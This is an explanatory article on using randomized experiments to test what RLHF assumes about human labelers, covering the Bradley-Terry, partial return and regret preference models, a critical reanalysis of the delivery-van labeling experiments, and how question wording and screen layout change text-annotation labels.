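# Randomized experiments on human labelers as tests of the assumptions behind RLHF

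## What does RLHF assume about the people who label, and what can a randomized experiment show?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. Developers use it where they cannot write down a rule for good behavior but people can recognize it, as with a simulated robot's backflip or a helpful answer to a question. The people who give the judgments, called labelers, may be students, online workers or professional raters, whom a developer hires, screens and instructs. To turn their judgments into a training signal, the developer has to assume something about how labelers arrive at them. A small body of research, most of it from 2025 and 2026, tests such assumptions with the methods of experimental psychology. Researchers randomly assign labelers different information or questions, then compare their feedback.

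### From two outputs to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure for agents that play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agent acts, and a labeler sees two one- or two-second clips of its behavior. The labeler picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the pair is dropped from the data. A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to assign a number to any piece of behavior. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that its behavior gets higher numbers. Labelers compare clips of the new behavior, and the process repeats.

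The labelers in that work gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which makes the method affordable. The assumptions about labelers matter because the reward model substitutes for their judgment on the rest, so a mistake in interpreting the labels also affects behavior that no one reviewed.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to text. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors first wrote sample answers for the language model to imitate, then ranked answers that the model had produced. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to tune the language model against it. They said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and themselves, not to any broader notion of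 human values. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but still train on people's comparisons, so Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, extends nearly all of his analysis of the labeler's role to these methods.

Between the choice and the reward model stands a formula. Developers call it a preference model, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If option A has reward r(A) and option B has reward r(B), the probability that a labeler chooses A is

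P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the rewards are equal, the probability that the labeler picks A is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it.

In training, the developer has the labelers' choices and uses the formula in reverse to estimate the rewards. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. With a reward gap of 1 in favor of A, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chooses A and 1.31 if the labeler chooses B. If 73 labelers in 100 choose A, the total loss is lowest when the gap is about 1, so training moves the reward model toward that gap.

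The answer depends on what one assumes about people. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, reasoning that people still make some errors no matter how obvious the better clip is. Under that assumption, the same 73 votes imply a gap of about 1.13. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and notes that it worked early on and remained in use.

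### States, actions and dynamics

Several of the assumptions concern behavior over many steps, and explaining them requires a few terms from reinforcement learning. As an example, a robot moves on a grid three squares high and five squares wide. It starts at the left end of the middle row and has to reach the right end. There is a hole in the square directly below the center.

The state is the square where the robot stands. An action is a move up, down, left or right, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The dynamics are the rules for how actions change the state. For example, on firm ground a move to the right takes the robot one square to the right. The reward is a number for each step. This example takes its values from *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026): −1 for every move, 10 for reaching the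 goal and −100 for falling into a hole.

The straight route takes four moves and earns 10 − 4 = 6. A detour along the top row takes six moves and earns 4. The difference is 2, so a labeler who follows the Bradley-Terry model would choose the straight route about 88% of the time.

If the ground is slippery, so that a robot on the center square slides into the hole with probability 1/3, the straight route earns 6 with probability 2/3 and −102 with probability 1/3, for an average of −30. The detour still earns 4, so any sensible labeler picks it, even though the rewards and her preferences are the same as on firm ground. If the ground is in fact firm and she only believes it is slippery, an algorithm that assumes her beliefs are correct will misread her choice. In the example Shaheen and colleagues give of this danger, people avoid a safe shortcut and the agent learns that they like long paths.

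With chatbots, labelers usually have little room for mistaken beliefs about dynamics, because the state is the conversation so far and the action is a whole answer, which gets a single reward. Training on longer tasks would bring the problem back.

### What the method takes for granted

Six assumptions about labelers come with this machinery. Developers seldom write them down.

- Labelers' choices follow a known formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that the training loss has no definite meaning until someone fixes the preference model. Even with Bradley-Terry in place a choice remains, because people might compare the sum of rewards within each clip (partial return) or how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones (regret).

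- The way of asking does not matter. Developers use scales with a tie option and scales without one, and mostly reduce both to a winner and a loser. Wording varies too. Coyne contrasts asking whether most people would find an output offensive with asking whether the system should be able to produce it, and a labeler could reasonably answer yes to both.

- Labelers know how the world works and what the agent can do. The slippery grid shows the first half of this. For the second half, imagine a labeler who thinks the robot too clumsy for narrow gaps and so prefers the plan that keeps clear of them, although the robot would have managed perfectly well.

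- Labelers report their own preferences. It is not obvious that developers always want them to. Coyne distinguishes labelers who extend the designers' judgment to new cases, labelers who supply evidence about some fact, and labelers who have authority to decide because they represent the public. A labeler in the first role ought to set her own taste aside. Another may treat the task as teaching, and choose the answer that she thinks will instill a good habit in the machine.

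- Those preferences are stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an implicit theory of measurement in RLHF: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many answers recovers the signal. They think this reasonable where one answer is clearly better, and doubtful for value-laden or unfamiliar questions, where people may put a preference together on the spot. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the same course, goes further. The classical theorem that lets one number represent a person's preferences requires them to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, and in his view essentially none of these conditions holds in RLHF.

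- Labelers can judge quality at the moment of labeling. The contractors of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over an average comparison, which is fair enough for a robot's gait. Whether a piece of advice was any good may only come out a week after the labeler has read it.

These are different kinds of claims. For example, a developer can fix a wrong formula by switching to a better one, but no formula helps much if the labeler has no settled preference to report. Even a large number of ordinary labels provides very little evidence about any of these claims.

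### Why existing datasets cannot settle the matter

One obstacle is that a person's behavior cannot be split uniquely into what the person wants and how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showing that for any behavior and any reward function, some way of planning connects the two. Someone who takes a detour may plan well and like detours, may hate detours and always do what she hates, or may want nothing at all and walk that way regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out ones like the last two, because they are among the simplest. The result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every state, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, and the observer needs information or assumptions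 from outside the behavior.

The other obstacle is statistical. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the potential-outcomes framework, which statisticians use to define cause and effect, to preference data. It treats a prompt with its two answers as the treatment and the label as the outcome. In principle, each labeler has a label for every pair she might have seen, but the data contain only her labels for the pairs she saw.

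The same notation works for beliefs. L(slippery) is the label a person would give a pair of routes if she believed the ground was slippery, and L(firm) is the label she would give the same pair if she believed it was firm. The effect of the belief on her label is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both, because she holds only one belief when she labels. A standard preference dataset also doesn't record which belief she held, since it consists of prompts, pairs of responses and labels.

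Even if someone recorded what labelers believe, comparing believers with non-believers would mislead if the two groups differed in other ways. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who write more technical prompts than other users and also like more technical answers, so the effect of the answer is mixed with the effect of the person. They call for targeted interventions to make up for what observational data lack.

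In an invented example, 100 labelers are cautious and 100 are bold. Cautious labelers choose the detour 80% of the time and bold ones 40%, whether or not they believe the ground is slippery, so the belief has no effect on their choices. But 75 of the cautious labelers hold that belief, compared with 25 of the bold ones. As a result, 70% of the 100 believers choose the detour, compared with 50% of the 100 non-believers. An analyst might well attribute this gap of 20 percentage points to the belief.

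### Random assignment

Random assignment removes this false effect. An experimenter tosses a coin for each of the 200 labelers to decide whether to tell them that the ground is slippery or that it is firm. The coin toss is unrelated to caution, so on average each group gets 50 cautious and 50 bold people, and in the example 60% of each group choose the detour. The experimenter does not have to measure caution, or even think of it, because random assignment also balances, on average, age, patience, gaming experience and anything else that people brought with them.

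A randomized experiment can test whether labels change when labelers' beliefs change but their wants stay the same. In a grid game, the experimenter can help keep their wants the same by giving everyone the same goal and penalties. The experiment does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann or reveal what any labeler wants.

Random assignment can show that the message changed the labels, but not how. Participants may have come to believe the message, or they may have guessed which answer the experimenter wanted. The result also applies only to the people who took part, and professional raters may differ from them.

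Experimenters can randomly assign people or trials. When they assign people, each participant labels under one condition, and the experimenters compare the groups. When they assign trials, each participant labels under both conditions, and chance decides which items fall under each condition or which condition comes first. Assigning trials usually detects smaller effects because a person's two scores tend to be correlated, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the variation between people (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*).

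This advantage can be hard to use when the experiment tries to change beliefs. A participant who has read that the ice is treacherous cannot easily forget it for the next trial, and one who reads both messages can work out what the study is about. Question wording and screen layout are easier to change from trial to trial. Many studies combine the two designs by assigning each person one message and shuffling the order of that person's tasks, so that fatigue does not affect one task more than the others.

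The unit of assignment also affects how much evidence an experiment provides. Suppose 100 people are each assigned one message and give 20 labels each, for a total of 2,000. Labels from the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the standard correction divides the total by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 2,000 labels carry about as much information on the effect of the message as 417 independent ones. An analysis that treats all 2,000 labels as independent will make the estimated effect look much more precise than it is.

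### How large, and how sure

An effect size measures how much difference a treatment makes. For choices, the simplest measure is the gap in percentage points. For ratings, psychologists often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. When d = 0.5, the averages differ by half a standard deviation, and a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower group about 64% of the time. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens warns that these cutoffs are arbitrary and that an intervention with d = 0.1 matters a great deal if it prevents suicides.

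He also warns about comparing values of d across designs. When each person serves in both conditions, researchers often calculate d by dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the within-person differences. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, this turns a "medium" d of 0.5 into 0.79 with no change in anyone's behavior.

A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in the estimate. If 60 of 100 labelers choose the detour after one message and 50 of 100 after the other, the estimated effect is 10 points, with an interval from about −4 to 24. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 6 to 14. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the "95%" describes the method. Over many valid studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect,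 but that is not the probability that this particular interval does. They also stress that a statistically nonsignificant result does not prove there is no effect. The first interval includes both zero and 20 points, so it would be a poor basis for telling developers that the message is harmless.

### A false assumption and a harmful one

Most of the six assumptions are surely false if taken literally, since no formula predicts people exactly and wording must matter at least a little to somebody. So when an experiment rejects an assumption, a developer still doesn't know how much worse the trained system is as a result.

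The same size of effect on labels can change a robot's behavior in one case and not in another. Suppose a mistaken belief lowers the share of labelers who choose the straight route by 10 percentage points. If the share falls from 88% to 78%, the straight route's reward advantage under the Bradley-Terry model falls from 2.0 to 1.3, and a robot that maximizes the learned reward still goes straight. If the share falls from 55% to 45%, the advantage falls from 0.2 to −0.2, and the robot takes the detour.

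*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in the assumed model of a person lead to errors in the inferred reward. The paper deals with learning from demonstrations, in which people act instead of choosing between clips, but the difficulty is the same. Its first theorem shows that, however small the error in the assumed model, one can construct a person whose behavior stays within that error and whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is adversarial, though, because the person departs from the model on exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

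Under milder conditions, their second theorem limits the expected squared error in the learned reward to at most 2/c times the average divergence between real and assumed behavior. The constant c measures how sharply behavior distinguishes between possible rewards. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit. The main condition, roughly, is that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. They also found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

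The harm also depends on which assumption fails. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly treating an irrational person as noisily rational did much more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, one simulated person plans only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a poor reward because the better one is too far away for her to consider. An algorithm that assumes she plans further ahead concludes that the poor reward must be nearly as good as the better one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies algorithms that are wrong about which options the person had. Some of these errors do little harm, but in the extreme case the person's choice is the worst of the options the algorithm assumes she had, and it learns the opposite of what she wants.

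To measure harm directly, researchers have to train a reward model on the labels from each condition, train a policy on each reward model, and score the policies against the true reward. They can do this in a grid game because they wrote the reward themselves. A chatbot's answers have no known true reward, and the nearest substitute is usually another round of human judgments, which rests on many of the same assumptions.

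## Do labelers' choices follow the formula the algorithm assumes?

The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that a labeler chooses one option over the other, and a developer has to decide what the numbers measure. When a labeler compares two whole chatbot answers, each number is the answer's reward. When she compares two segments, short stretches of an agent's behavior over several steps, researchers have proposed at least three quantities that the numbers could measure, and these can lead to opposite predictions for the same pair.

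### Three quantities

The usual quantity is partial return. The other two also depend on how good the agent's position is, which takes two more terms. V*(s) is the total reward that a perfect player can expect to collect from state s onward. Q*(s, a) is the total that the player can expect after first taking action a in that state and then playing perfectly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define the quantities as follows:

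- partial return = the sum, over all steps, of the reward
- regret = the sum, over all steps, of V*(state) − Q*(state, action)
- change in expected return = partial return + V*(last state) − V*(first state)

A preference model puts one of these into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward. Regret goes in with a minus sign, because less of it is better:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(B) − regret(A)))

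In their example of a disagreement, a delivery van loses 1 for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal, so V* is 50 − 6 = 44. In segment A it drives three squares toward the goal, and in segment B it drives three squares away and picks up a coin on the last one. The partial returns are −3 for A and −2 for B, so the partial return model predicts that 73% of labelers choose B. But A leaves the van three moves from the goal, with 47 still to earn, and B leaves it nine moves away, with 41 to earn. The regret of A is 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 and the regret of B is 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5, so the regret model predicts that 99% choose A.

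If 99% of labelers do choose A, an algorithm that assumes partial return can fit their choices only by assigning A's three squares about 5 more total reward than B's. It then wrongly attributes to the road a reward that comes from reaching the goal.

In this example the change in expected return is 0 for A and −5 for B, which is regret with the sign reversed, as it always is when the dynamics involve no chance. The two measures differ on the slippery grid from the previous section, where the best plan is the detour, worth 4, and crossing the icy center is worth −30 on average. Suppose a robot crosses the ice without falling and earns 6. Its change in expected return is 6 − 4 = 2, compared with 0 for the detour, so the change-in-expected-return model predicts that 88% of labelers prefer the crossing. The regret of the crossing is 4 − (−30) = 34 however it turned out, so the regret model predicts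 that practically everyone prefers the detour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and compared such cases to buying a lottery ticket, which is a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

The models also differ in what the labeler must know. She can add up rewards without knowing anything about the rest of the game, but to judge regret she needs a fair idea of the best play. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model, in which she needs to understand only the dynamics under the policy she is evaluating. Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) replaces V* with whatever future reward the labeler expects, rightly or wrongly, and shows that an algorithm can still infer her goals from such choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula,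 which has separate terms for the reward a person has seen and the reward she anticipates.

### What people do without any steering

Knox and colleagues compared partial return with regret on 1,812 labels from 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, without randomizing any treatment. Regret predicted the labels better, but neither formula predicted individual labels well. The average loss was 0.62 under partial return and 0.57 under regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the label the worker chose.

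The more convincing evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return. In these pairs, the workers still tended to choose the segment that had improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. If their choices had depended only on partial return, there would have been no such tendency.

Other researchers have acted on this result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labelers without using partial return, because partial return does not match human judgments. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to models that reason in steps, on the grounds that people judge an unfinished piece of work by how they expect it to continue. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the issue mostly disappears in ordinary chatbot training, because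 a whole answer counts as one step and the preference models are then effectively the same.

Knox and colleagues were also confident that training and the labeling screen could influence people's choices, a causal claim that has to be tested with an experiment.

### Five experiments with a delivery van

The version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 has five experiments, two more than the first version, from 2025. In most of them, participants learn to drive a van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. A plain road square subtracts 1, a brick square subtracts 2, a roadblock subtracts 1, and a coin adds 1. Participants play practice rounds, label pairs of segments of up to three moves, and take a quiz on the rules. For each pair, they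 can choose the left path, the right path, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers drop the "can't tell" answers.

Teaching everyone the reward makes the test possible, because the researchers can then calculate what each formula predicts for every pair. If participants judged the vans by their own tastes, a label that contradicted partial return might mean either that the labeler used another formula or that she liked brick roads.

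Participants worked out which van did better under rules that somebody else had written and explained. The test therefore can't establish whether people use the same formula to express their own wants, which may be vaguer and may conflict.

The researchers measured conformity to the formula in two ways. They calculated each label's probability under the formula, using the reward scale that fit best. They also counted how often labels matched the ones the formula gives without noise. The table shows these match percentages, but its p-values come from the tests on the probabilities.

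| Experiment | People per group | Target formula | Match, control | Match, treated | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 50 control, 64 treated | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | < 0.01 |
| Display | 50 control, 65 treated | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | < 0.01 |
| Training | 10 | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | < 0.01 |
| Training | 10 | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | < 0.01 |
| Question | 9 | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | < 0.05 |
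| Question | 9 | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | 0.685 |
| Transfer | 10 | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | < 0.01 |
| Transfer | 10 | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | > 0.05 |
| Tunnel | 9 or 10 | change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | 0.876 |
| Tunnel | 9 or 10 | regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | 0.412 |

In all four experiments that targeted both partial return and regret, the control group's labels matched regret more often than partial return, which suggests that people in this game look ahead without intervention.

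While labeling, one group of Mechanical Turk workers saw each segment's partial return, called the "score", and another saw its regret, called the "opportunity cost". A control group saw no number. Nobody told the workers to use the numbers, but the first two groups' labels moved a long way toward the formula for the number they saw. The researchers call this a proof of concept, since a developer who could display such numbers would already know the reward and not need labelers.

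The comparison in the table may not be randomized. The control group closely resembles the sample of Knox and colleagues. Both have 50 people and nearly the same number of labels (1,793 and 1,812, each including 375 from a second stage of data collection), and in both studies an error prevented participants from seeing the consent form. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their experiments as randomly assigned, but if the control group took part before the others, chance did not decide who saw the numbers.

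The groups also labeled different mixtures of pairs. The first stage had 39 people in the score group, 43 in the opportunity cost group and 42 in the control group, and the second stage added 25, 22 and 8, respectively. Second-stage pairs account for 46%, 41% and only 21% of the labels in those groups. In each of these pairs, one van reached the goal or a sheep early, which often makes the choice easy. The researchers also removed anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, so the remaining labels on pairs offering that choice could hardly disagree with either formula.

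The difference in mixture cannot explain the whole effect. Even if the control group had the same mixture as the treated groups and every second-stage label matched the formula, its match with partial return would rise only from 48.6% to about 65%, and its match with regret from 55.9% to about 67%, while both treated groups reached 75%.

A developer can teach labelers a formula without knowing the reward, and the training experiment tested this approach with participants from Prolific, another recruitment site. One group learned to compute partial return as the "score so far", and another the "biggest possible final score", which ranks segments that start on the same square exactly as regret does. Both groups practiced on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and were told how not to choose. For instance, the partial return group was told to ignore whether a van looked likely to score more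 later.

Everyone then labeled 50 pairs of paths, but the groups also saw different questions. The trained groups had to say which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned, while the control group had to say which path they preferred. The experiment therefore tests the training and the question together, so it can't show whether the trained groups had formed a lasting habit or were simply answering the question on the screen.

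The three groups labeled the same 500 pairs, which removes the problem of unequal mixtures. Labels shifted toward both formulas, but the shift toward the regret formula was much smaller (7 percentage points compared with 22), partly because the control group started closer to that formula.

This experiment changed only the wording of the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had proposed candidate wordings and chosen among them by ranked-choice voting. Asking about immediate outcomes moved the labels toward partial return by 10 points, while asking about decision-making had no detectable effect. The researchers had planned for ten people per group but settled for nine, because they had not found a tenth for the regret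 group who passed the checks and the pool of participants might have changed if they had kept looking.

Training would be far more useful if labelers could learn a formula in a toy game and apply it elsewhere. In the transfer experiment, participants trained on the delivery game and then labeled routes in a spaceship task with asteroid fields, gold nuggets and a different reward. Training in partial return carried over to the new task, but training in regret did not.

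The researchers suspect that fatigue explains the result. In a survey afterward, the regret group found it harder to focus than the partial return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated themselves as less skilled at working out their quantity (4.6 against 6.0), although they agreed with their formula more (6.6 against 4.8). All three differences were statistically significant. But 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale, so the regret group doesn't seem to have been exhausted. Partial return needs only addition, while working out the highest possible final score requires finding the best route through an unfamiliar map. That difference in difficulty could produce the same result without fatigue.

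To separate regret from change in expected return, the researchers added tunnels. A van that enters one comes out of another at random, and one exit has a sheep on it. They tested two questions, each meant to move labelers toward one of the formulas, but neither did so significantly. However, labels from the question aimed at change in expected return fit regret significantly better than the control group's labels did. The main text gives this result as p < 0.05 and the appendix as p < 0.01. It is one comparison among several and may be due to chance. If it is real, a developer who rewords a question to suit an algorithm could move labelers toward a formula that the algorithm does not use.

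### How many observations are there?

The p-values in the table were calculated by counting each label, rather than each person, as a unit. The researchers don't say this explicitly, but the test statistics in their appendix are too large for the units to be people. For the display experiment they used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every unit in one group with every unit in the other and counts how often the first has the higher value. With 64 people in one group and 50 in the other, the count cannot exceed 3,200. The appendix gives 1,418,607, which is possible only with thousands of labels as units. For the training experiment they used the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences within matched pairs and adds up ranks. Ten pairs of people can give a total of at most 55, but the appendix gives 6,366.

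Labels from the same person resemble each other, so the correction from the previous section applies. Suppose 10 people give 50 labels each and the correlation between one person's labels, called the intraclass correlation, is 0.1. The number to divide by, called the design effect, is then

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9

and the 500 labels are worth about 500 / 5.9 = 85 independent ones. The margin of error grows by the square root of 5.9, or about 2.4 times.

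The published results do not include the correlation, so 0.1 is only an assumption. Applied to the match percentages in the table, it has quite different consequences for different results:

| Experiment and target | Gap in points | 95% interval, labels independent | 95% interval, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display, partial return | 26.7 | 24 to 30 | 21 to 33 |
| Display, regret | 19.9 | 17 to 23 | 14 to 26 |
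| Training, partial return | 21.8 | 16 to 28 | 8 to 36 |
| Training, regret | 6.6 | 1 to 12 | −7 to 20 |
| Question, partial return | 10.4 | 4 to 17 | −5 to 26 |

These intervals are rough because they ignore the matching of pairs between groups, which adds precision, and use a large-sample approximation that overstates precision for groups of nine or ten. The effects of displaying numbers and of training in partial return seem reliable, but the effects of regret training and of the reworded question could be due to chance differences in who was in each group. The null results are just as uncertain, since nine people per group are too few to establish that a question about decision-making has no effect.

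An analysis that uses people as units would not have to guess the correlation. One would calculate a match percentage for each person and check how often randomly regrouping the same people gives a gap as large as the real one. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 people into two groups of 10, so even a small experiment can give strong evidence if nearly everyone responds to the treatment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have released their data, so anybody could run this test. They did use people as units for the survey on fatigue. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study of people teaching preferences to a robot, avoids the problem because each of its 101 participants served in the conditions being compared and the analysis pairs each person's results.

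Some of the published test results also look odd. For example, the appendix compares match rates of 86.3% and 60.0% in the transfer experiment and reports p = 0.049. With close to 500 labels per group, a gap that wide would give a p-value many orders of magnitude smaller. Either this test used far fewer labels or one of the figures is wrong.

Another concern is that the researchers removed and replaced people who failed the quiz or preferred hitting a sheep. In the training experiment they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Random assignment balances the groups at the start of an experiment, but these removals left the control group with only the half who passed the checks, while the regret group kept nearly everyone. If those who passed without special training were unusually careful, the comparison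 would understate the effect of regret training. In the question experiment the removals were more even across groups but more numerous, at 33 of 60 people.

### Better conformity, worse driving

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked whether labels that fit a formula better lead to better agents. They split each dataset at random into training sets of equal size, repeated the split ten times, learned a reward from each set, and computed the best policy for that reward. They scored each policy against the true reward and counted how many came close to perfect play.

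In the display experiment, labels from both treated groups led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's labels at almost every training set size. Training labelers in regret also helped when the algorithm assumed regret. But when the algorithm assumed partial return, labels from people trained in partial return gave poor results. With larger training sets, that algorithm did better on labels from people trained in regret than on labels from people trained in partial return.

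The cause is that adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change the formula's predictions when both segments have the same number of moves. Suppose the true reward is −1 per move and the algorithm learns +1 instead. Every three-move segment's total rises by 6, so the predicted labels stay the same, but the best plan is now to drive around forever. Only pairs in which one van finishes early can reveal the error, and there were just 72 of these among the 500 pairs. When the researchers added 50 artificial labels for pairs in which one van reaches the goal early, the partial return algorithm performed better on every group's data.

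Knox and colleagues proved that if labelers choose by regret and the algorithm assumes they do, unlimited labels on all possible pairs are always enough to find a reward function that makes the right behavior optimal. Partial return does not guarantee this. One of their counterexamples is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and an even gamble between losing 10 and winning some amount. A labeler who goes by partial return and never errs prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is 11, but the algorithm cannot determine the amount from her labels. If she chose by regret, her labels would differ between the two cases.

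This gives developers a reason to want labelers to choose according to regret, whether or not people do so naturally. Using regret takes more computation, because it depends on the best possible play, which the algorithm has to approximate again as its estimate of the reward changes.

In the question experiment, labels from both groups given a reworded question led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's labels did. This was true even for the question about decision-making, which had no detectable effect on the labels themselves. The result is weak evidence that the rewording helped, because all ten splits used labels from the same nine people and the difference may reflect who was in which group.

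### Measurement or steering?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change people to fit an algorithm, which may seem backward. They reply that they change only how a person turns her underlying reward into choices, not the reward itself. On this view, training a labeler is like getting someone to report temperatures in Celsius, which changes the number she reports but not the temperature.

Within the delivery game, the evidence is fairly convincing that the treatments did more than teach people the game better. Everyone learned the same reward and passed a quiz on it. In the display and training experiments, the labels that best fit each formula came from the group steered toward that formula. If the treatments had only improved understanding, one group's labels should have fit best under both formulas. The researchers concede that a better grasp of the reward may still explain some of the effect.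 The question experiment hints at this, since labels from the group that judged decision-making fit partial return slightly better than the control group's did.

But partial return and regret, unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit, don't carry the same information, because partial return leaves out where the van is heading. Participants noticed the omission. When the researchers asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those trained in partial return averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, while those trained in regret averaged 6.3. Some people in the partial return group presumably gave labels they thought were wrong.

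How much this matters depends on the labelers' role. If they are extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, teaching them a rule is ordinary job training. But if they have authority because they represent the public, a rule against considering the future takes away part of what they were asked to decide. Coyne counts the wording of instructions among the design decisions that developers often justify only partly or not at all.

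Ghafouri and colleagues doubt whether labelers have settled preferences at all. If a labeler has none, there may be no underlying reward for the training to leave unchanged, and a new question may help create the preference it appears to record. The delivery game cannot test this because the researchers supplied the reward. To defend their reply for preferences that people bring with them, the researchers would need to measure separately what participants want, for example through choices with real consequences before and after the training.

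## Do wording, screen layout and suggested answers change labels on text?

Developers usually treat the labeling screen as if it records a judgment without affecting it. The reworded question in the delivery game gave some reason to doubt this, but that experiment had only nine people per group. Experiments on labeling text are much larger. Most come from a group of survey researchers and statisticians in Germany and the United States, and several are part of *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation from LMU Munich. People in the group's randomized experiments sorted tweets or checked figures in company reports. Their labels are not RLHF preferences, because they did not choose between chatbot answers.

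### What survey research predicts

Beck compares labeling to answering a survey, because in both a person sees some material and picks from a fixed set of answers. Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television or asking whether it should "allow" them. Such changes affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Three explanations from survey research apply to labeling, and they lead to different predictions.

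Satisficing means settling for a good enough answer instead of weighing all the options. A labeler who satisfices will tick one box when several apply. They will also favor whichever answer finishes the item sooner, a habit survey researchers call motivated misreporting.

Anchoring means relying too heavily on a value one has already seen. If people anchor on a label suggested on screen, their answers will move toward it whether it is right or wrong.

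Order effects come in two kinds. One depends on what the previous item contained. A mildly rude tweet may look harmless after a vicious one (a contrast effect), or it may look worse by association (assimilation). The other depends only on how many items the labeler has already done, because people get tired, bored or more practiced.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists ordering, anchoring and fatigue among the difficulties of collecting preferences, but for several of these it cites research on recommender systems.

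### Twenty tweets, six versions

The group's first study, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), had 1,007 people from Prolific label 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. It used three ways of asking, each with and without a "don't know" option, which made six versions of the task.

In one version, labelers saw all the categories on a single screen. In another, they first answered whether the tweet contained hate speech, and saw the question about offensive language only if they said no. In the third, they first answered whether it contained offensive language, and saw the question about hate speech only if they said yes.

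Kern and colleagues report that people labeled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech on the single screen, 46.6% when the hate question came first and 39.3% when it came second. For offensive language, the figures were 40.0%, 35.4% and 33.8% in the same order.

Motivated misreporting would produce this pattern. When the hate question came first, "yes" finished the tweet and "no" led to another question, and this version produced the most hate labels. When the offensive language question came first, "no" finished the tweet, and about 27% of labels fell outside both categories, compared with about 18% when the hate question came first. But the routing could also have had this effect on diligent labelers, because anyone who found a tweet hateful but not offensive had no way to say so in the version that asked about offensive language first.

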